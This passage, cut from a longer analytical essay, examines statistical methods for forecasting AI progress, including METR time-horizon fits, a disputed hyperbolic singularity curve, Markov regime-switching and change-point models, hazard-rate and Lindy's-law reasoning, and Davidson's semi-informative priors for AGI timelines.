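The credible intervals are also too narrow, as the author admits, because the model treats the human times as exact. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, commented that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. The rest had expert estimates, and he recalled that for some tasks with both figures, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The longest tasks matter most for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down with the latest models.

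Forecasts for 80% reliability also depend on whether they are for a task of average difficulty or a randomly chosen one. The linear curve reaches one month in February 2029 for the average task but in October 2030 for the random one, because unusually hard tasks pull the success rate down. The author first thought that METR's method overstated 80% horizons about tenfold for this reason. METR's researchers disagreed, and Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such models as not yet thoroughly explored but unlikely to move the horizons outside their confidence intervals.

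### The dispute over a hyperbola

A hyperbola would be a much more dramatic alternative to the exponential. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-5's release, proposed

H = C / (t_S − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, C is a constant and the horizon becomes infinite at the date t_S. The exponent q sets how abruptly this happens. With q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and larger exponents did better still.

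| Exponent q | Date of infinite horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

Another LessWrong user, gjm, found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in ordinary units. Ge and colleagues' error table has the same flaw, though there it favoured an S-curve. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons in the same way, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note that there was "so far no experimental confirmation" of the idea.

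The original results also gave reason to doubt the hyperbola. The fit kept improving until q reached 40, although the author considered only exponents up to 3 plausible, by analogy with physics. As q grows and t_S moves further away, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, just as (1 + x/n)^n approaches e^x for large n. The best-fitting curve was therefore close to an exponential. The t_S dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have since passed, and the time horizon is still finite.

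The Bayesian reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it, just as they contained almost none about the ceiling of an S-curve.

A later argument for hyperbolic growth uses a different definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post forecasts, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI will match people on tasks of every length in about 2026 or 2027. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a defender of this approach argues from theory and from AIC scores that the trend is hyperbolic, but grants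 that METR's own measure probably grows exponentially.

Both claims can be true. In METR's equation, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task time t rises. The line for people and the line for an AI cross where

log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

An AI that does better than people on short tasks but worse on long ones has a larger α and a steeper slope β. If its slope falls to match the human one, the denominator reaches zero and the crossing point becomes infinite, even if the AI's 50% horizon is only a few days. A horizon defined by the crossing point can become infinite on a particular date while METR's measure stays on its exponential trend, with no change in what drives progress.

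## Markov regime-switching models and why they forecast poorly

A broken line can show when the pace of AI progress changed in the past, but it doesn't give the probability of another change. Markov regime-switching models estimate that probability. Economists use them for series that seem to alternate between periods of different growth, such as national output and exchange rates. The models usually fit past data well, but their forecasts are often no better than those of much simpler methods.

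### Hamilton's model

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated US economic growth as a process that shifts now and then between a positive rate and a negative one. Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains the method with a simpler version, in which growth in period t is

yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ

Here sₜ is the regime, either 1 or 2. Each regime has its own growth rate, m₁ or m₂, and εₜ is random noise. If the economy is in regime 1, it stays there next period with probability p₁₁ and moves to regime 2 with probability 1 − p₁₁. The probability of staying in regime 2 is p₂₂. These probabilities don't depend on how long a regime has lasted, so regime 1 lasts 1/(1 − p₁₁) periods on average.

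For US output, regime 1 is expansion and regime 2 is recession. Growth averaged 4.5% a year in the quarters that the National Bureau of Economic Research, the recognised authority on US recessions, counts as expansion. The expansion continued into the next quarter after 95% of them, which implies that expansions last 20 quarters on average. Hamilton obtained very similar values from the output data alone.

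### Inferring the current regime

Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model includes a filter, a calculation that updates the probability of each regime with every new figure. Let P be the probability that the last period was in regime 1. Before the new figure arrives, the probability of regime 1 in the next period is

Q = p₁₁ · P + (1 − p₂₂) · (1 − P)

Once growth is known, Bayes's rule gives the updated probability

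P′ = Q · f₁ / (Q · f₁ + (1 − Q) · f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ measure how likely that growth figure is under each regime. The denominator is the likelihood of the new figure under the whole model. Forecasters estimate the growth rates, the noise and the transition probabilities by choosing the values that make the product of these likelihoods over all periods as large as possible.

To see how the filter works, suppose AI's time horizon grows by 3.0 doublings a year in a fast regime and 1.7 in a slow one (doubling times of about four and seven months). Each regime has an 80% chance of continuing for another year, and yearly growth varies around the regime's rate with a standard deviation of one doubling. P starts at 50% because the forecaster doesn't know which regime applies. If the horizon then grows by exactly 3.0 doublings, P rises to 70%, because that growth is 2.3 times as likely under the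 fast regime as under the slow one. The chance that the next year is also fast is 62%, because the regime may change in between. A second year at 3.0 raises P to 79%, and a third to 83%.

The filter has worked well on recessions. Since 2005 Hamilton has published each quarter's recession probability one quarter later, without revising it afterwards. He reports an "excellent out-of-sample record" at matching the bureau's dates. But each probability describes a quarter that has already ended, and forecasting requires predicting the regime of future quarters.

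### The forecast

Let λ = p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1, which measures how persistent the regimes are, and let μ be the long-run average growth rate, with each regime weighted by its share of the time. If ŷₜ is the current growth rate, averaged over the two regimes with the filter's probabilities, expected growth k periods ahead is

E(yₜ₊ₖ) = μ + λᵏ · (ŷₜ − μ)

The gap between current and average growth shrinks by the factor λ every period, so expected growth returns geometrically to the average. The extra growth that a forecaster can ever expect from starting in a good regime is the sum of all these shrinking gaps:

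(ŷₜ − μ) · λ/(1 − λ)

In the AI example, λ is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The two regimes are equally common, so the average rate is 2.35 doublings a year. The table shows the forecast when the fast regime is known to apply now.

| Years ahead | Chance of the fast regime | Growth in that year | Total doublings | Total at the average rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 0.39 |
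| 2 | 68% | 2.58 | 5.32 | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.49 | 7.81 | 7.05 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.40 | 12.65 | 11.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.35 | 24.47 | 23.50 | 0.97 |

The difference never exceeds 0.65 × 0.6/0.4, or 0.975 of a doubling. On a logarithmic chart, the forecast starts out steeper than the average trend and then runs parallel to it, at slightly less than twice its level. That gap is about the usual error in a single METR time horizon, or about five months of progress at the average rate. It is smaller for a forecaster who has to infer the regime. After two years at 3.0 doublings a year, the filter gives a 79% probability of the fast regime, which raises the long-run forecast by only 0.57 of a doubling.

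The current regime would matter more if regimes were more persistent. If each regime had a 90% chance of continuing, the long-run difference would be 2.6 doublings, and at 95% it would be 5.9. The difference is finite for any probability below 100%, so the forecast eventually runs parallel to a single exponential. If λ is zero, knowing the current regime does not improve the forecast at all, as Krolzig (2000) explains in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*.

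Krolzig also points out that the model gives a full distribution of outcomes, which need not be symmetric or bell-shaped. In the example, the chance of five fast years in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which would produce 15 doublings apart from the noise. The chance of five slow years in a row is 8%, which would produce 8.5. The resulting time horizons differ by a factor of 90, which the central forecast of 12.65 doublings does not show. A single exponential with ordinary error bars would not show that the most likely number of doublings is at the top of the range. The full distribution may be more useful than the central forecast for anyone planning for extreme outcomes.

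### The record on exchange rates

The dollar's long swings against other currencies in the 1970s and 1980s looked like regimes. Engel (1994), in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?*, fitted the model to quarterly changes in 18 exchange rates from 1973 to early 1986. The model fitted 13 of the rates well, all between countries that are not close neighbours, and Engel forecast those 13 over the next five years.

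| Quarters ahead | Smaller error than a random walk with drift | Smaller error than a forecast of no change | Correct direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 of 13 rates | 6 of 13 | 147 of 260 forecasts (57%) |
| 2 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 of 247 (52%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 114 of 221 (52%) |

The errors are mean squared errors, and most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The model was better at predicting whether an exchange rate would rise or fall in the next quarter. Guessing by coin flip would do at least as well about 1.7% of the time if the 260 forecasts were independent, but they probably were not, since exchange rates that share a currency tend to move together.

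Engel suggests that the weak results may be due to the Louvre accord, which the major economies signed in February 1987, about a year after the data used for the fit ended. The accord appears to have stabilised exchange rates. That may have created a third regime, with little drift or variation, which a model fitted to the two earlier regimes could not include.

### Why the true model can lose

Forecasts from a regime-switching model can do worse than a random walk even if the model is correct. *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (Dacco and Satchell, 1999) showed mathematically that slightly misjudging the future regime is enough to lose the whole advantage of knowing the right model. The paper illustrated this with the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar.

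A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the two growth rates differ by G, and a forecaster predicts one regime's rate and picks the wrong regime a fraction q of the time. The wrong picks add q · G² to the mean squared error. A forecaster who ignores regimes and always predicts the long-run average instead adds π · (1 − π) · G², where π is the share of time spent in regime 1. Picking a regime is therefore only worthwhile if

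q < π · (1 − π)

The right-hand side is at most 25%, and in the AI example it is exactly 25%. Someone who knows the fast regime applies now and assumes it will continue is wrong 20% of the time one year ahead, which is better than the long-run average, and 32% of the time two years ahead, which is worse. The right-hand side is smaller when one regime is rare. If an economy spends one quarter in seven in recession, a forecaster must be wrong less than about 12% of the time to beat the long-run average, but someone who never predicts a recession is wrong 14% of the time.

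Hamilton's formula weights the rates of both regimes by their probabilities. If those probabilities are exactly right, it cannot do worse on average than the long-run rate, but forecasters have to estimate them. Dacco and Satchell argue that mean squared error is the wrong way to judge such models. Engel's results on the direction of change partly support this view.

Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, measured how much better the correct model forecasts than a simple linear one. They simulated data from regime-switching models with settings close to Hamilton's estimates for US output. They then fitted a regime-switching model and a linear model to at least 160 observations and forecast up to eight periods ahead. Across 2,000 repetitions of each set-up, the regime-switching model reduced the average absolute error by at most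 12% and the root mean square error by at most 7%. These gains were for forecasts one period ahead and had almost vanished at eight periods.

They also divided the forecast error into its sources. Ordinary random shocks mattered most one period ahead. Further ahead, failure to predict future regimes accounted for 40–65% of the error. Errors in the parameter estimates contributed 10–15%, and uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing. A better filter would therefore hardly have improved the forecasts, and better parameter estimates would have helped only a little. Future switches would still be random even to someone who knew the current regime and the exact transition probabilities.

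The linear model does nearly as well because it also lets growth return gradually to an average. Hamilton shows that the average growth rate set by the regimes follows a linear rule, in which a fixed fraction of any departure from the long-run average carries over to the next period. The regime-switching model gains only by recognising a switch more sharply, and that advantage fades at the rate λ.

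### When they do better

Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, derive the weights on past observations that minimise the expected squared forecast error. The standard method estimates each regime's growth rate almost entirely from the periods that probably belong to that regime, so the estimate is noisy if the regime has been short. Giving some weight to the other regime's periods adds bias but reduces the noise.

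Suppose the AI forecaster has data from five slow years and two fast ones, and knows that next year will be fast. If the two rates are 1.3 doublings apart and the noise is one doubling, Boot and Pick's formula weights each fast year at 40% and each slow year at 4%. If the fast years averaged 3.0 doublings and the slow ones 1.7, the forecast for next year is 2.7, compared with 3.0 from the fast years alone. This reduces the expected squared error by 7%. The adjustment shrinks as more fast years accumulate.

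If the regimes are known for certain, the benefit of optimal weights disappears in large samples. Boot and Pick show that it persists when the regimes have to be inferred, and that it is then largest when the regimes differ a lot and the forecaster is unsure which periods belong to which. In a test on US output, they forecast 124 quarters, each outside the data used to fit the model. Forecasts with the optimal weights significantly outperformed the standard regime-switching forecasts and also improved on a range of linear models.

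Krolzig reports that adding a third, high-growth regime and modelling output and employment together greatly improved forecasts of US output. Regime-switching models can therefore beat simple models in some cases, but those cases have long data series in which the same regimes keep returning.

### AI regimes that do not return

AI does not have such a series. Its growth rate appears to have changed once, in about spring 2024, after some five years at a slower pace. One switch in five years gives an estimated 20% yearly chance of leaving the slow regime, as in the example above. The fast regime has not ended, so the record so far is most probable if the chance of staying in it is 100%, and a fitted model would then forecast fast growth forever. But even a 30% yearly chance of staying would produce a run of two and a half years about 5% of the time. If the slow regime keeps its 80% chance of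 continuing, the long-run advantage of being in the fast regime now could be anything from a tenth of a doubling to unlimited.

This is an extreme case of a common problem. Hamilton (2005) notes in *Regime-Switching Models* that series often contain few switches, which makes transition probabilities hard to estimate if they depend on other variables, so most applications assume the probabilities are constant. The number of regimes is also hard to establish. If there is only one regime, the probability of staying in it has no definite value, so the usual statistical test for adding a second regime does not work. In a later survey, Hamilton makes the same objection to BIC, the score one analyst used to prefer two joined lines for METR's horizons. The objection applies there too, because the date of the join has no meaning if the slope never changed.

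More data would not fix the two-regime model's assumption that AI progress returns to 1.7 doublings a year when the fast regime ends. Economies do go back into recession, and Hamilton argues that even a change of government policy should have some chance of reversing. But a driver of AI progress that has run out does not start again, and there is no reason for the next driver to produce the same pace as any earlier one. When reinforcement learning slows down, AI progress could fall well below 1.7 doublings a year, or a new driver could raise it above 3.0. Engel's model had the same problem after the Louvre accord, when exchange rates may have entered a regime with no precedent in the data.

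Hamilton's model can represent a permanent change if the probability of staying in the final regime is set to 100%. The forecast is then a straight line at the latest growth rate, the same result as extending Epoch AI's or Korenblit's broken line. Such a model can describe any number of past breaks, but it assumes there will be no more.

### Drawing a new growth rate

Change-point models allow for regimes that never return. As Hamilton describes Siddhartha Chib's 1998 model, a series stays in its current regime with some probability each period and otherwise moves to a new one. Hamilton suggests drawing the new regime's parameters from a normal distribution centred on the old ones. Chib's model fixes the number of breaks in advance, so the last regime is permanent, and Hamilton writes that it is not clear how to forecast with the model.

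*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) extends Chib's approach to allow new breaks during the forecast period. The method treats the parameters of all regimes, past and future, as draws from a common distribution, estimated from the size and duration of past breaks. The forecast averages over possible break dates and new parameters. For US Treasury bill rates, this method forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons, where ordinary regime-switching forecasts lose their advantage.

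The centre of the distribution that new growth rates are drawn from determines the long-run forecast. The table compares three versions of the AI example, all starting in the fast regime with a 20% yearly chance of a change. In the first numerical column, growth alternates between 3.0 and 1.7 doublings a year. In the second, each change draws a new rate from a distribution with an average of 2.35. In the last, the new rate is on average the same as the old one.

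| Years ahead | Rates alternate | New rate drawn around 2.35 | New rate drawn around the current rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 doublings | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 30.0 |

If new growth rates are centred on a common average, expected growth again returns geometrically to that average, and being in the fast regime now adds at most 2.6 doublings. If new rates are centred on the current one, the central forecast is exactly the single exponential at 3.0 doublings a year, and breaks, however frequent, only widen the range around it. If a new rate typically differs from the old one by 1.3 doublings a year, the possible breaks alone give the forecast a standard deviation of 4.3 doublings after five years, or a factor of about 20 in either direction, and 11.4 doublings after ten years.

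The forecaster must therefore choose between a common average and the current rate, and AI's history provides almost no evidence for either choice. It contains only two observed growth rates, which average 2.35 doublings a year. If growth rates follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval for the true average runs from about −6 to 11 doublings a year. Pesaran and colleagues' method can still produce a forecast from so little data, but the forecaster's prior assumptions about the common distribution would largely determine it. Prior assumptions would also largely determine the predicted size of future changes, because there is only one past change to estimate it from.

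Perron (2018) takes a similar approach to random level shifts and adds two features to make future shifts forecastable. One pulls the level back towards an average after a shift, which in the AI example corresponds to the column centred on 2.35. The other lets the probability of a shift depend on variables that can be forecast. For AI, research effort would be a natural candidate.

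## The chance per year that a new driver arrives

A regime-switching model estimates the chance of a new regime from past switches, but AI progress has clearly switched only once. Other forecasters base their estimates on the time since the last comparable advance, or on the amount of research aimed at finding the next one. Both of these approaches use a hazard rate, and one formula covers them.

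### From a hazard rate to a probability

Let λ(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and let S(t), the survival function, be the chance that no new driver has arrived by then. In a short time dt, a fraction λ(t) · dt of the remaining probability disappears, so dS/dt = −λ(t) · S(t). The solution is

S(t) = e^(−Λ(t))

where Λ(t) is the hazard added up from now until t. If the hazard is constant at 0.2 a year, the chance of no arrival is e^(−0.2), or 82%, after one year and 37% after five. The chance of an arrival within the year is therefore 18%, slightly less than the hazard. The average wait is 1/0.2, or five years, and the median wait is ln(2)/0.2, or 3.5 years.

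A constant hazard has no memory. If ten years pass without an arrival, the average wait from then on is still five years.

### Cumulative research as the clock

Suppose that research brings the next driver closer, and that each doubling of all the research done so far brings it equally close. Let K be cumulative research, measured for example in researcher-years, and let the hazard be a constant a per unit of ln(K). While research grows from K₁ to K₂, the hazard adds up to a · ln(K₂/K₁), so

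chance of no arrival = (K₁/K₂)^a

With a = 1, each doubling of research has a 50% chance of bringing a new driver, whether from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The hazard per calendar year is a times the yearly growth rate of K, so the forecast depends on how fast research grows.

If a constant number of people have worked on the problem for T years, K is proportional to T, and the chance of no arrival in the next t years is (T/(T + t))^a. With a = 1, this chance falls to 50% when t = T. This is Lindy's law, the rule that a thing that has lasted T years is expected to last about T more.

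Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the word "about" is ambiguous, because the law could describe either the median or the mean remaining life. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining life equals the age so far, but the mean is infinite because of a small chance of extremely long lives. The mean equals the age only when the exponent is 2, and the median is then only 41% of the age, so no exponent satisfies both versions of the law.

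If research grows exponentially at rate g, then K₂/K₁ = e^(gt), so the chance of no arrival is e^(−agt) and the hazard is constant at a · g. A stock of research that doubles every two years has g = ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a year. With a = 1, the chance of a new driver is then 29% within one year and 50% within two. The table compares three histories of research, all with a = 1.

| Years ahead | Constant effort, nine years so far | Stock doubles every two years | Stock doubled every two years, effort constant from now on |
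| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 25% | 65% | 51% |
| 5 | 36% | 82% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 97% | 78% |

In the last column, the hazard falls from 0.35 a year to 0.08 after ten years, even though nobody cuts research, because each year's work adds a smaller proportion to the stock.

### Why the logarithm

In the simplest research model, the hazard, or arrival rate of innovations, is proportional to the number of researchers rather than to the logarithm of that number. Aghion and Howitt use this model in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), where innovations arrive at random and each one multiplies productivity by a fixed factor. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, so does the hazard, and innovations should come faster and faster.

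The record of the twentieth century doesn't show that. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that research effort had grown for decades while the growth rate of productivity stayed roughly constant. He proposed

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ sets how existing technology affects new research. If φ is below zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For any φ below 1, solving the equation makes A proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)), apart from a starting value that soon stops mattering. With φ = 0, doubling cumulative research doubles A. With φ = −1, it raises A by only 41%. If each 1% rise in A has the same chance of bringing a new driver, then each 1% rise in K does too, and harder ideas simply mean a smaller a.

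Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density on its doubling schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In such a field, research effort has to keep growing to hold the arrival rate of new drivers steady.

Kortum's *Research, Technological Change, and Economic Growth* (1997) reaches a logarithm by another route. Researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw matters only if it beats the best one so far. After K draws, the next is a record with probability 1/(K + 1). Multiplying the chances of failure gives

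K₁/(K₁ + 1) × (K₁ + 1)/(K₁ + 2) × … × (K₂ − 1)/K₂ = K₁/K₂

This is the formula with a = 1, and it holds for any continuous distribution of techniques. But a new driver has to beat the old best by a wide margin. If the chance that a draw exceeds x falls as 1/x², a draw is only a ninth as likely to triple the old best as to beat it at all. For drivers, a should therefore be much lower than for small improvements.

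Ord derives the same formula from ignorance. Suppose each unit of research has a constant chance k of success, but nobody knows k, and every value up to some maximum c is equally likely. Averaging e^(−kK) over those values gives

S(K) = (1 − e^(−cK)) / (cK)

which is close to 1/(cK) once K is large, so the chance of no arrival between K₁ and K₂ is again K₁/K₂. Ord works in time, but the algebra is identical for research. Here the true rate never changes. The estimated rate falls because a long search without success is evidence that k is small.

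Ord also explains that Lindy's law eventually fades if k cannot be arbitrarily close to zero, and disappears if the underlying hazard grows exponentially with time. Exponential growth in a field's research effort makes the hazard grow this way, so Lindy's law is a poor guide to such a field, even for someone who knows nothing else about it.

### Two forecasts from Lindy's law

Scott Alexander applied the law to AI twice in May 2026. In his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, he dated the current trend from 2019, seven years earlier, and gave a 22% chance that it would end within two years. This matches the median version of the law, since 1 − 7/9 is 22%. But he also says that a process will continue "on average" as long as it already has, which requires an exponent of 2 and gives a 40% chance.

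The starting date matters just as much. He mentions that AI had been improving dramatically since 2017, which would give an 18% chance of a change within two years. But he also states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape, and most estimates put AI's last change in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives 50%. None of these numbers is the chance of a plateau, because a change of shape can also be an acceleration.

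In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates how soon a discovery might match the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The transformer dates from 2017, so the median wait is nine more years, and the chance of a match within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he puts the 25% point at five years (more exactly, 5.3).

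His answer depends on which advance the next one has to match. The table applies his rule to every landmark he lists except the invention of neural networks in the 1950s.

| Advance to match | Years before 2026 | Chance of a match within three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% |
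| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% |

The bottom row applies to forecasters who count reasoning training as the latest driver. The list also reflects hindsight. It includes nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, in 1986. Recent steps look larger than old ones of similar importance, which makes the waits between drivers look shorter.

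The rule also uses only the time since the last advance, ignoring the earlier gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. A week after a breakthrough, it would give even odds of another within the next week. Under a constant hazard, the three landmarks in the 16 years after 2010 instead imply a rate of 0.19 a year, or a 17% chance of a landmark of some size each year. With only three events, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 4% to 42%.

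Alexander answers the objection that ideas get harder to find by saying that fields gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. This is the case where research grows exponentially and the hazard is constant. If he is right, the nine years since the transformer help predict the next wait only as evidence about the rate, and the earlier gaps are equally useful. He thinks the recent growth in the number of AI researchers will bring the next advance sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and treats the law as an upper bound on the wait.

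The law's other justification is that an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend. Alexander's example is a geyser whose sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, so another eruption within the hour is likely. But people don't arrive at AI trends at random, because more of them come as a trend becomes famous. According to a comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, if the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, the typical observer lives one doubling time before it arrives. This matches the research formula with a = 1, in which the median wait is the time research takes to double.

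### Davidson's priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He based the forecast only on cumulative inputs to AI research and the fact that nobody had developed AGI by the end of 2020.

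His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, by which an event that has not happened in n trials has a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next. With one trial a year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given a 91% chance of success in the first ten years, and 99% if each month counted as a trial. Davidson therefore replaced it with

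chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson took 1/300 as his central value for the first trial, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and set v to 1. After 64 failed years, the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years is about 4%. After many failures, n/v is much larger than N, so the formula approaches v/n, which is the hazard in the research formula when a equals v. Davidson's preferred range for v, 0.5 to 1, is therefore also a range for a.

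He then varied the definition of a trial, using a calendar year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run.

| Clock | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures are the chance of AGI by 2036. Inputs that grew faster produced more trials over the 16 years, so changing only the measure used to count trials nearly quadrupled the central estimate. Davidson gave weight to all three measures and to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%.

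Estimating the chance per year from inputs also requires a forecast of those inputs. For computing power, Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, objected to the whole approach. The commenter called the first-trial probability "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial and that we could learn nothing about later trials from its chance of success. Davidson concedes that the inputs are subjective and that the first-trial probability affects the result most. He estimated it by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, and called the arguments from those comparisons fairly weak.

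This objection has less force for new drivers. Nobody had ever built AGI, so Davidson had only failures to count, and his result depended heavily on his starting assumptions. New drivers have arrived before, so a forecaster can estimate their rate from those arrivals, however few, without assuming a chance of success for a first trial in 1956.

### How fast research is growing

The missing number is the growth rate of AI research. The sources reviewed in the Open Philanthropy report put it between 3% and 21% a year. The report's preferred measure is a count of peer-reviewed AI papers, which rose 11.4% a year over about two decades. For research in general, the report used the growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014, which was 4.3% a year. Computing power has grown much faster. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth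 in the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. The table shows what each rate would imply with a = 1 if it applied to the cumulative total.

| Measure of research | Growth per year | Chance of arrival within one year | Within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US research workforce | 4.3% | 4% | 12% |
| AI papers | 11.4% | 10% | 28% |
| Highest of Davidson's sources | 21% | 17% | 44% |
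| Stock doubling every two years | 41% | 29% | 65% |
| Computing power of the largest runs | 300% | 75% | 98% |

If we measure time by the number of papers published, the chance that a new driver arrives within three years is close to Alexander's 25%. The match is a coincidence, because his figure comes from nine years of waiting and this one comes from the growth of the literature.

The last row is almost certainly wrong. Seven years passed between the transformer and the first reasoning models. At fourfold growth a year, computing power would have risen about 16,000-fold, and with a = 1 the chance of going that long without a new driver would have been 1 in 16,000. Matching the 0.19 landmarks a year since 2010 requires an a of about 0.14 for computing power and 1.7 for papers.

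Once fitted this way, the clocks all give the same forecast as long as their inputs keep growing at the old pace. But if growth in computing power slowed from fourfold to twofold a year while papers grew as before, the hazard would halve to 0.09 a year on the computing clock and stay at 0.19 on the paper clock. Both inputs have grown throughout the deep-learning era, so past data can't yet show which clock is better.

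### Searching early or late

The hazard may depend on how well the current driver is working, as well as on the amount of research. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that frontier laboratories won't risk a new approach while scaling up language models still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have. He then expects progress to resume from where it left off.

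The time horizon has recently doubled about three times a year. At that rate, a six-month delay before a new driver arrives would leave the horizon permanently 1.5 doublings, or a factor of about 2.8, below the trend. If laboratories faced a hazard of 0.35 a year from the start of their search, the average wait would be 2.9 years, and the horizon would fall nearly nine doublings below the trend. Alexander's "few months" corresponds to a hazard of about 2 or more a year, so he is assuming that the next driver already exists and only needs to be identified and scaled up.

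Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether laboratories are waiting to search for a new driver. One agreed that they are content to scale for now and would all switch to searching together. Another thought the race to AGI already gives them reason to try everything, and guessed that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is doing so. A third argued that frequent retraining contributes to lock-in. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, is a popular candidate for the next breakthrough, but it is of little use to a company that trains a new model every couple of months.

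Genewein and colleagues describe a large research community "frantically working" on continual learning, longer memory and more reliable agents, which they regard as evolutions of the current paradigm. They think more radical changes, such as new architectures or optimisation methods, will likely come in response to hitting a ceiling.

The chip industry began early, with engineers at Bell Labs building a working metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor by 1960, about six years before the midpoint of the preceding wave. Commercial versions came only around 1964. The evidence from AI is mixed. The apparent standstill in the year after GPT-4, followed by faster progress, would fit a search set off by a slowdown. But the labs were probably already working on reinforcement learning before anyone could have been sure that pretraining was slowing.

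Economic theory suggests that the search for a new driver may come from outside the leading companies. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the current leader does no research because the profits from an innovation would replace those it already earns, whereas an outsider has none to lose. Frontier laboratories do a great deal of research, so the model does not describe them literally, but it does imply that a forecaster should watch newcomers and academic groups too.

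### Automated research

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which could raise the hazard. Suppose cumulative research doubles every two years, and AI then doubles the research done by the same people and machines. If effort goes on growing at its old rate, cumulative research after t years is

K(t) = K₀ · (1 + 2 · (e^(gt) − 1))

With a = 1, the hazard rises from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. The chance of a new driver within one year rises from 29% to 45%, and the median wait falls from 24 months to 14. The increase is temporary, because once most of the stock dates from after the speed-up, research again grows at its old rate and the hazard returns towards 0.35. A single doubling of productivity brings the total forward by at most two years. The hazard stays high only if the growth rate itself stays higher, which requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one.

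METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which roughly matches this example. But that estimate is a poor measure of the search for new drivers. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. AI can help with such changes by running experiments and checking results, but it still lags on work that needs judgment, such as choosing what to try next. Genewein and colleagues also warn that self-improvement might stall if evaluation methods don't improve as quickly as the systems. Automated research could therefore speed up the current driver a good deal while doing little to find its successor, and it could even make the current driver run out sooner.

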